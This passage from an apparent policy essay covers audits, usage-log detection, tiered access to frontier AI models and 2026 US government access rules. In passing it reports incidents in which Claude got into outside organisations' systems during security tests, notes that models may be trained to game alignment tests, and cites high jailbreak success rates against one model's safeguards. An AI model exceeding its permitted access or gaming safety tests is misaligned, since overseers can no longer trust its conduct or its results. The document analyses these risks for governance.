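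METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff for the review. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public risk report understated how much Anthropic's work was accelerating. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, so outsiders can't fully check them.

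Auditors don't yet agree on how to measure some of the risks, so better access won't settle everything. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for telling whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests and reported the scores correctly without knowing whether the model is safe.

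### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Under its newer agreement with METR, Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Most auditors will need paying clients, whereas METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give METR free use of their models.

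An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much that can distort an audit. Before the inspection study described earlier, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the same regulator on a scheme in which factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. But an audit often sold for less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

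The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- An independent agency returned unannounced to 20% of the sites, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

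Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. The changes cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the same period, the same auditors reported more truthfully on plants in the new system than on plants that still hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also responded by cutting their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

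Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. An AI provider that copied only the random assignment might get much less than an 80% improvement. It could copy the rest at fairly low cost to customers by collecting audit fees into a common fund and sending a second auditor to one customer in five. The second visit works well for facts an auditor can recheck, such as whether every employee has a hardware key. It works less well for judging whether a model might deceive its developer, since two honest auditors could disagree.

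Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its auditors. Those in the lowest tier can conduct only narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access after it finishes its current review, which is close to graduated access for the auditor.

### What an audit of a customer can show

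A customer audit mostly covers security and paperwork. The auditor can check who has a login, whether former employees still have one, and whether the firm had permission for each system it tested. Some ordinary security audits establish only that a company has suitable controls on the day of the visit, while others test whether the controls worked over several months. Daybreak's requirement for hardware keys is a check of the first kind.

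An auditor usually has to rely on a sample, which is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. Kestrel Lane, the invented security firm, had written permission for all 200 of the sessions its auditor checked. If the auditor chose them at random, he can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the firm's sessions lacked permission. If the firm ran 20,000 sessions, about 300 could still have lacked it. If only one of the 20,000 was an attack, the auditor had a 1% chance of picking it.

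The auditor could examine more sessions, but doing so for thousands of customers would be expensive. Even at $300,000 each, which is what an AAL-1 audit of a developer might cost, auditing 5,000 customers would cost $1.5 billion. Customer audits would have to be much less thorough, so a provider could reasonably use them to find careless firms but would need another way to catch attackers.

### What a flag in a usage log proves

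A provider's log covers every session, which makes it useful for finding a rare attack. It records only the requests sent from an account and the model's answers, so the provider can't tell from the log alone whether the account's owner or a thief typed a request, whether a client had agreed to a test, or what anyone did with the answer.

Providers can't read every session, so they use automated detectors, which run into a problem of base rates. Suppose a provider has 100,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

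innocent users flagged = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of flags that are right = 9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 out of every 100 users the detector flags are innocent, even though it seems accurate. It would make sense for the provider to demote every flagged user automatically only if stopping one malicious user were worth the harm to about 111 innocent ones.

A high rate of false alarms might be acceptable for some capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's strict biology filters in a reply that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that missing very few dangerous requests means blocking a significant number of harmless ones, and that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are. But blocking a request harms an innocent biologist much less than a two-year demotion would. A provider can therefore stop a session on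 a weak signal and leave the user's access level unchanged until someone has reviewed what happened.

Human review is practical in this example, since one reviewer spending 20 minutes on each flag could get through all 1,009 in about nine weeks. Review would also clear most of the innocent users, but not all of them. If the reviewer correctly identifies 8 of the 9 malicious users and wrongly judges 1% of the 1,000 innocent ones to be malicious, the provider would demote 8 malicious users and 10 innocent ones. Because more than half of the demoted users would have done nothing wrong, they need a way to appeal.

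The provider might wait for a second flag before it acts, which would help most if the detector's mistakes were random. In that case, if the detector runs every month, about 11% of innocent users will get at least one flag in a year, but far fewer will get two in the same quarter. The mistakes probably aren't random, though. A firm that tests security for a living will keep making requests that look like attacks, so the detector will keep flagging it for the same innocent reason. The provider would learn more by comparing the firm with others in the same trade than by counting its flags.

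A flag is also more likely to be correct in a group where malicious users are common. If 1,000 of the 100,000 users were malicious instead of 10, about 48% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A provider could therefore take a flag on a week-old account with a false address more seriously than one on a hospital's account, if it had evidence that such accounts are riskier.

Anthropic's search of its own logs shows how much material there can be. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and identified three incidents in which Claude had got into outside organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first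 scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

These were Anthropic's own test and training records, and the first scan looked for internet access rather than wrongdoing, so the figures don't give an error rate for a misuse detector. They do show that a clean result depends on searching the right files, because the first scan missed an incident in records the company already had.

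### Does good conduct at a low level predict good conduct at a high one?

No one seems to have published a comparison of the same AI customers at successive access levels. In lending, a borrower's record has some predictive value, as the South African lender's first-time borrowers defaulted twice as often as its repeat borrowers. But a second loan is much like the first, whereas a model that writes working attack code gives its user opportunities that an ordinary model doesn't.

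Careful habits probably carry over from one access level to the next, so a firm that reports incidents on time and closes old accounts at level 1 is likely to keep doing so at level 2. Restraint is harder to judge, because a user who never misused a weak model may never have had much to gain from misusing it. METR's reasoning about Anthropic's models applies to users too, since harmless behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions when the capacity for harm is small.

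Suppose 1,000 users apply for the top level. Of these, 100 are careless and 10 are attackers who have behaved perfectly while they wait. The provider's audits identify 80 of the careless users, who are held back, and the other 920 applicants move up. The share of careless users falls from 10% to about 2%. The share of attackers rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, because all the users held back were careless users and not attackers.

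Work at a higher level may also require new skills. At level 1, Kestrel Lane's staff read each answer before using it. At level 3 they would supervise AI agents that run for days, and a perfect record of reading answers doesn't show that they can do this. The provider could treat the first few months after a promotion as a trial, with more audits and a small number of agents. It could then compare the results with each firm's earlier record, and would soon learn which parts of that record help predict how a firm does at the higher level.

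### How long does a clean audit last?

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

METR's review of misalignment risk shows how quickly an audit can go out of date. It covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and came out on 20 October, 97 days later. By then Anthropic was already offering Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 to security teams. The review was still useful as a judgement of the company's methods, which change more slowly than its models.

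Findings need different expiry dates because some go out of date faster than others. If there is a 10% chance each month that a change invalidates a finding, the finding has a 53% chance of still holding after six months and a 28% chance after a year. If the monthly chance is 2%, it has a 78% chance of still holding after a year. The first rate might suit a finding about how a particular model behaves, and the second a finding about how a firm manages its logins. Illinois's annual audits are therefore better suited to checking a company's procedures than to assessing the behavior of the model it currently sells.

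Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep audits of matters that change slowly, such as management, with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. METR has come to a similar view. It considers regular assessments of whole companies more promising than one-off tests when a model is released (*Progress Report*, 2026).

A change of owner, a serious incident or a new type of work could trigger a new review of a customer. The provider might also replace the model, which would make part of the customer's audit out of date. It would be unfair to treat that as an unmet obligation, because the customer didn't cause it. The provider could let the customer keep its existing access while it arranges the new audit, and wait for the result before granting more.

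### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Law firms, hospitals and security companies may refuse to let a provider store their sessions. This reduces the risk of theft, because a large store of such sessions is worth stealing.

A provider can still run its detectors while a session is in progress and keep only the result. This protects the customer's text, but it makes the base-rate problem worse. In the earlier example, the reviewer would have 1,009 flags and no sessions to read, so could not clear the 1,000 innocent users.

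The customer could keep the sessions itself, while the provider would store a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. An auditor could later visit the customer, choose some sessions from the provider's list of fingerprints, and check that the customer's copies match. Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to protect sensitive material in audits of developers, such as showing it to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it.

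A customer that keeps no copies either has a blank record, which is evidence of neither good nor bad conduct. The provider could leave such a customer at its current level rather than promote it based on sessions that nobody can check. If the customer had agreed to keep copies and then couldn't produce them, the missing files would be an outstanding obligation. Deleted sessions can't be handed over late, so the provider would have to decide what the customer could deliver instead.

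## Where does the comparison with funding rules break down?

Funders can cap an advance, count what remains of it and demand repayment, but an AI provider can do few of these things with access to a model. A Philippine official who loses the receipts for a cash advance can settle it by paying the money back, but a security firm that has deleted the session records it promised to keep has nothing equivalent to return. A refused user also has more alternatives than a refused charity, and a provider, unlike a ministry, earns money by granting access.

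### A small advance and a small amount of access

A tranche caps how much money a recipient can waste or steal. The harm may be greater than the money lost, since people may die because a clinic never opened, but the funder can stop paying and ask for its money back.

The price of AI access is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's work on downloadable models, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

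The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt with either of two Anthropic models cost roughly $85. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lets customers at the lowest paid level spend $500 a month, enough for five attempts at that price. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into. Still, limiting newcomers to $500 of spending a month wouldn't limit the damage they could do to anything near $500.

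A limit on what the model may do is more useful. Toh and Jain point out that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse. On their scale, a level 2 system carries out plans with human checkpoints, while a level 3 system acts for long periods with delegated authority. A provider could give newcomers level 2 access and require a good record for level 3. This would make a single session less dangerous but would not cap the possible loss, because the user could still copy attack code and run it elsewhere.

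The user also can't undo the harm. An Indian charity that breaks its grant conditions refunds the money with interest, but a firm that leaks a hospital's records can't restore the patients' privacy. A deposit or an insurance policy could compensate the hospital, up to the amount the firm could afford to put up.

### Obligations to tick off and obligations to judge

An official settles a cash advance by accounting for the full amount with receipts and returned cash. No similar sum can show that an AI company's safeguards are adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that AI companies publish. One company's policy listed identity checks on heavy users, login controls, caps on requests and isolated storage for model weights, but it scored 0% for proof that its containment measures were sufficient. An auditor could confirm fairly quickly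 that each measure exists, but whether the measures are enough depends on who attacks and how hard they try.

It is easier to prove that safeguards are inadequate than that they are adequate. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The first result is enough to show that GLM-5.3's safeguards are inadequate, but the second doesn't rule out that a more skilled attacker could get past Anthropic's.

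The obligations that an AI user might owe therefore fall into two groups.

| The user owes | The obligation ends when | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly shipment report | The complete form arrives | Tick off |
| A repair to a named flaw | A retest no longer finds the flaw | Tick off |
| An audit fee | The payment clears | Tick off |
| Hardware keys for all staff | Every account on the staff list has one | Tick off |
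| Adequate safeguards against misuse | A reviewer finds them convincing | Judgement |
| Sufficient checks on its own customers | A reviewer thinks they would catch a front company | Judgement |
| Proper supervision of AI agents | A reviewer trusts the people in charge | Judgement |

One set of rules can contain both requirements that are easy to check and requirements that need judgment. The November 2026 chip rule exempts computing time used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if someone files an online report with specified contents. A clerk can check whether that report has arrived. But according to Holland & Knight, suppliers are also expected to find out whether anyone in China directly or indirectly controls a data centre's customers. Competent lawyers could disagree about what counts as control.

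A hold suits only obligations that a customer can meet by completing a definite task, such as sending a report. The customer knows what to deliver, can usually deliver it without anyone's agreement, and can correct a mistake quickly. If a provider mislays a report and wrongly places a hold, the customer can end the hold by sending the report again. A hold for inadequate safeguards has no clear end point, because a doubtful reviewer can always ask for more. If 500 customers all had sound safeguards and reviewers misjudged 5% of them, 25 customers would be on hold with no fault to correct.

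The provider can avoid much of this problem by treating the delivery of a review separately from its findings. The user must deliver an outside review of its safeguards by a set date, and doing so ends the hold even if the findings are bad. The findings then go into the audit history, and the provider weighs them when it decides whether to promote the user. A user with weak safeguards would still stay at its present level, but the provider would give reasons for that decision, and the user could dispute them.

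A user can meet definite obligations and still miss their purpose. The Indonesian road projects described earlier filed their accounts on time while more than a quarter of the money went missing. A firm that must give every employee a hardware key will do so, but it may spend less on training because nobody measures it. Providers would therefore still need to audit some users whose paperwork is complete.

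American and Indian public funding officials also have to judge whether what a recipient has delivered is good enough. The Philippine rule contrasts most sharply with AI because it leaves someone else to judge whether the spending did any good.

### Late payment and misuse

If an official can't account for last month's cash, the funder has reason to worry about the next advance, because the same person will be handling the same kind of money. An unpaid AI bill is much weaker evidence of misuse, because criminals have good reason to pay on time to avoid attention.

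Suppose a provider has 1,000 users, of whom 10 intend to misuse its models. If 10% of the honest users and 5% of the malicious ones pay late each year, a hold for late payment would stop 99 honest users and an average of 0.5 malicious ones. The hold would mostly affect users who are short of money.

Some payment evidence does matter. OpenAI removes credits from an account when someone disputes the payment that bought them. A series of such disputes may mean that the user is committing fraud with stolen cards, while an empty account suggests only that the user has run out of credit.

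OpenAI calls its payment-based levels "Trust Tiers" on its billing page, although they measure trust only in a narrow sense. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on the company's forum, describes an older version in which the top level required $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait. The current top level, called Grow, requires $500 in total purchases and allows a customer to spend up to $200,000 a month. It lists no waiting period, which was the only requirement in the older version that a rich attacker couldn't meet by paying.

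OpenAI limits the problem by keeping model access separate, so reaching a higher usage tier doesn't open every model. Anthropic has moved further from payment. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed four tiers, which customers climbed by buying between $5 and $400 of credit. By 2026, according to Anthropic's help page *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, the company assigned tiers automatically and customers couldn't move up by making a purchase. The page doesn't list what the assignment depends on, so customers no longer have even a crude rule for reaching a higher tier.

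A provider could keep payment holds fair by limiting each one to the service the user hasn't paid for. An unpaid bill would stop further paid use but wouldn't block a promotion, which only a missing safety report would do. Audit fees are harder to handle fairly, because users must be audited to be promoted and a small laboratory may not be able to afford an audit. A common audit fund, like the one tested in Gujarat, could charge users according to their size.

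The same objection applies to holding back a country's chips over a missed investment pledge.

### Where a refused user can go

A village that loses its road grant has few other funders to ask, and the farmers in the Malawi fingerprinting experiment had hardly any other lenders. An AI user who loses access has several alternatives, the most readily available being an open-weight model.

Estimates of how well these models substitute for closed ones depend on what the researcher measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the day when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison using Epoch AI's index of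 cybersecurity skills, where GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found a longer gap on those with private questions, perhaps because developers can't prepare for them as easily.

| Estimate | Skill measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days, or 177 for the best American one |
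| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

A one-month lag also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that an earlier Moonshot model was at least four months behind, and more likely six, but added that the months are "denser" now because models improve more in each one.

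The delay seriously harms a bank that has to defend itself against the newest attacks, because the bank stays several months behind for as long as it is demoted. An attacker who needs only a model good enough for one particular job can wait. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, an attack worth 1,000 today is worth about 949 in six months, so the refusal reduces the attack's value by about 5%, provided the target is still vulnerable by then.

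Defenders can use the wait to find and fix vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start before similar models reached attackers, and that its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. By the time they published, about five months after Anthropic announced the model, GLM-5.3 had come out with comparable skills. Restricting a model for a few months is worthwhile if the partners fix what they find in that time, but it does little good if they find flaws faster than the flaws can be fixed.

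Some commentators think the delay is already too short to matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries that nobody can now reserve offensive AI for well-meaning users. But RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* found in September that most documented criminal use still involved closed models, which providers can monitor and withdraw. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was seeing attackers using cheap open models or buying access to AI systems from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

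A user who switches to an open-weight model also leaves most safeguards behind. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and risky biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Nobody keeps a usage log unless the user chooses to. If a demotion drives a customer to such a model, the provider can no longer see what that customer does, which is a reason to make the lower level good enough that most demoted users stay.

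The largest open-weight models need more than a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A refused user would have to rent that hardware or pay a company that already runs the model, so compute providers could check who the customer is, but the current rules wouldn't require them to. Thirty-five H100s come to about 553,000 TPP, less than a twentieth of the threshold in the November rule. That rule also doesn't cover customers from most countries.

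A simpler alternative for a demoted user is to apply to another closed provider, which may not know of the demotion. A shared register, if competition law allowed one, or a single approver would prevent this. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the US government would approve the partner lists of both Anthropic and OpenAI, although the White House called participation voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* noted that Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched the same day, matched or beat both companies' models on at least one independent benchmark.

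A refused user may also borrow or buy someone else's account. A sudden change in usage can alert the provider, but identity checks and hardware keys do little if the account's owner cooperates.

Buyers of chips could also rent them abroad before the November rule restricted this. Dylan Patel, founder of the hardware analysis firm SemiAnalysis, said that renting was easy for Chinese companies and made some of the export restrictions pointless, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Holland & Knight note that the new rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company, so renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule, but suppliers still have to find out when a customer is doing this.

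*Asymmetry by Design* proposes a head start for defenders, which would help even if every attacker eventually got an equivalent model. The proposal needs principled criteria for deciding which defenders belong in which tier, but the paper leaves these to future research, including trial runs among organisations that might receive access.

### Who earns money from a promotion?

A ministry earns nothing by approving another cash advance. Aid donors with a budget to spend are a partial exception, as their failure to enforce conditions showed, but even they don't profit from each payment. An AI provider expects to earn more from each customer it promotes. At OpenAI, moving from the Launch tier to Grow raises a customer's monthly spending limit from $5,000 to $200,000. That is harmless when the customer is only buying more requests, but if the same step also opened a more dangerous capability,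 the sales department would have a large financial interest in a safety decision.

Suppose a provider could promote 100 customers who would each pay an extra $5,000 a month, or $6 million a year in total. It estimates a 10% chance per year that one of them causes an incident costing other people $100 million, of which the provider would pay $5 million. Its own expected cost is $500,000 a year, so it promotes all 100. The expected harm to everyone is $10 million a year, more than the $6 million the customers pay for the upgrades.

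Providers do have some reasons to be careful. An incident could damage a provider's reputation or lead the government to restrict a whole model, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Either would cost the provider far more than it earns from one customer's upgrade. So providers have more reason to prevent a disaster that makes the news than to pursue late reports.

A provider can also profit by refusing people access. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that keeps its best AI model for selected partners and sells a weaker one to everyone else. The company earns extra profit from the gap for as long as it withholds the better model, and ordinary competition among weaker models doesn't remove that profit. The paper predicts that customers will split into two distinct groups, one with much better capabilities than the other. A scheme based purely on safety would produce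 the same split, so an outsider couldn't tell from the split alone why a provider's rival was in the lower group.

A ministry can delay a payment out of spite or favouritism, but it rarely competes with the charities it funds. An AI provider may sell its own security product to the same clients as a firm like Kestrel Lane, which would give the provider a commercial reason to find fault with that firm's audit.

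Definite obligations help with both problems. A provider that lifts a hold before the report arrives leaves two dates in its records that an auditor can compare. If it keeps the hold after the report arrives, the customer can show a receipt. Favouritism is much harder to detect in a decision about whether someone's safeguards were adequate. The provider could also avoid tying its reviewers' pay to sales, though the same executives would still oversee both the reviewers and the sales team.

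### What a demoted user keeps

Funders can recover some of what they gave, such as unspent cash. They can't recover money the recipient has already spent on training its staff, but the staff usually can't use that training to harm the funder.

A demoted AI user keeps everything the model produced. That may include working attack code, a list of unpatched flaws in other people's software, or a method the user's staff can now use without the model. Similarly, a cloud customer that loses access to chips may already have trained a model and copied the weights elsewhere.

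The user can also train another model on the outputs, which is called distillation. thezvi judges that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude to build Kimi K3, but that this was nowhere near the whole explanation for the model's performance. The Decoder quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who also thought distillation alone couldn't explain the results. Even partial copying matters here, because closing the user's account doesn't affect a model that the outputs have already helped train.

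Demotion is a weaker threat if the user keeps some of the benefits of the higher level. In the earlier example, permanent demotion from a level worth an extra 10 a year deterred misuse with gains of up to 18. If the user can keep 4 of the 10 by reusing old outputs, demotion deters only misuse with gains of up to 10.8.

A provider could ask a demoted user to certify that it has deleted its files, but could not check this. The provider would do better to control the outputs earlier. Partners could read the most sensitive findings and test repairs inside the provider's own system, without downloading attack code. This would slow down honest work, and a user could still photograph a screen.

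Some outputs lose their value quickly. A list of software flaws, for example, is dangerous only until the makers have fixed them and users have installed the updates. When a provider demotes a user for a serious violation, it could therefore search the logs for flaws the user found and warn the affected companies first. Knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus doesn't expire, so a provider has more reason to be strict before giving access to such a capability than after.

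### Where the comparison holds

Chips are the part of AI access most like money, because an inspector can count them. The formula for an unsettled cash advance carries over with little change:

*U* = chips delivered − chips accounted for − chips returned

Suppose a data centre has received 10,000 chips, returned none, and can show an inspector 9,940. *U* is 60, and the supplier holds the next shipment of 5,000 until the operator finds the missing chips or documents what happened to them. Each shipment works like a tranche of funding. A large operator can't easily replace the held shipment, and it only has to deliver an accurate inventory. It also has a known address and owners, and will want newer chips every few years.

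Large users of hosted models are in a similar position. A bank whose thousands of staff use a frontier model has a contract, an administrator and a constant need for the next version. It could move to an open-weight model, but it would fall months behind the attackers it has to defend against. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes requiring usage logs from cloud companies, and these could also be used to check whether the bank's reports were complete. A hold for a missing incident report would probably work on such a customer about as well as the Indian rule works on a charity that needs next year's grant.

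A small unaccounted share still matters more with computing power than with grant money. An Indian ministry can tolerate a charity never accounting for 0.6% of its grant. In the data centre, 0.6% of the chips is 60, enough to run a model the size of Kimi K3 without any log being kept.

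## Who decides, and what protects a user who is wrongly refused?

When a data centre can't account for 60 chips, someone has to decide whether the operator miscounted or sold them. If they wrongly decide that it sold them, an honest operator loses its next shipment. Companies that use AI models run a similar risk. In June 2026 a US government order cut off every customer of two Anthropic models and gave them no way to ask for their access back.

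### What each decider knows and gains

An AI developer knows the most about what a user has done with its own models because it has the logs. It can also act within minutes. But it can't see what the same user did with a rival's model, and it rarely has intelligence about who is behind a front company. It also earns money when it moves users to a higher level of access, and it may compete with the firm it is judging.

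A government can combine reports from several developers with police and intelligence files, and can stop a refused user from moving to another provider. But it sees a customer's sessions only if a developer hands them over. Controlling access also benefits the government by giving its agencies an early look at new models and giving it bargaining power over companies and other countries. Officials probably expect more blame for an attack they failed to prevent than for useful work they held up, so they have a reason to refuse doubtful cases.

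The public body that Toh and Jain recommend could apply one standard to every developer's customers and would lose no revenue by refusing a customer. It would start with less information than a developer or a government, so it would need legal power to obtain logs and would need staff who could interpret them.

Its independence would also depend on who appointed and funded it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. An office that takes such orders couldn't credibly hear complaints against the government. The European Union's AI Office has a firmer basis because, as RUSI notes, published law lets it demand documents and evaluate models. But those powers concern developers and their models, not customers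 whom a developer has refused.

### The June order and the June directive

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" received it, and would work with the government to choose those partners. The order authorises no compulsory licensing and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

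This arrangement gives access to the government first, the trusted partners second and everyone else last, as in a staged release. Users don't gain earlier access by building a record.

Ten days later the government used a different power. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a later lawsuit. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

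One of the customers was Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes litigation software. Its founder states under oath in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) that he learned of the directive when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a project. The directive had no end date and no procedure for customers to request that their access be restored.

Legion sued on 23 June. The government meanwhile let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive. Legion, which had been without the models for 18 days, dropped its case. No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful, and the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit had any effect.

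### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with about 20 customers. The company had expected to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or allow so few, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI accepted the government's request as a short-term step, but said it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and others who needed them. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

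Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August. Three days later they discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but they didn't plan to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". During the 30-day review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use, according to press reports cited by Protect Democracy. Open-weight models are exempt, but officials told the companies they were considering including them, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

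By August, roughly 100 organisations had early access to models as trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, but the government hadn't explained how to get it. Rothrock, whose firm wasn't on the list, didn't know why other organisations had been chosen over his, whether any competitor was among them, or how to apply. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualified (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

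Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the partners' names and the programme's legal basis. The government refused on 30 October, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed. According to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary on the small news site Bot Mutiny, the withheld records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that tell AI developers which partners the government has cleared.

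In explaining why it withheld the messages, the government said it drew its list of partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. This suggests that developers propose customers and the government approves them. The government may consider a customer's past conduct, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

In the most recent commitments, from early December, six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have a board committee at each company review its compliance by the end of January. The commitments don't address refused customers, and neither step would show a customer why it isn't a trusted partner.

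### The government's security case

Officials grew worried after Anthropic warned in the spring that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic had alarmed everyone in Washington, but accepted there was "some truth to it". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos and that Chinese developers were racing to catch up, so the government couldn't treat the risk as one company's problem.

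The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the review to existing controls on sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses. Early access gives agencies time before a model's public release to look for ways people could abuse it. Agencies may also know which weaknesses hostile states are already exploiting, information a developer usually doesn't have.

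Speed and some secrecy can also be justified. If a model lets attackers into hospital networks, holding a month of hearings before suspending it would leave them free to use it during that time. A published test could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and a published list of partners would show attackers which banks didn't have the newest defences. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*.

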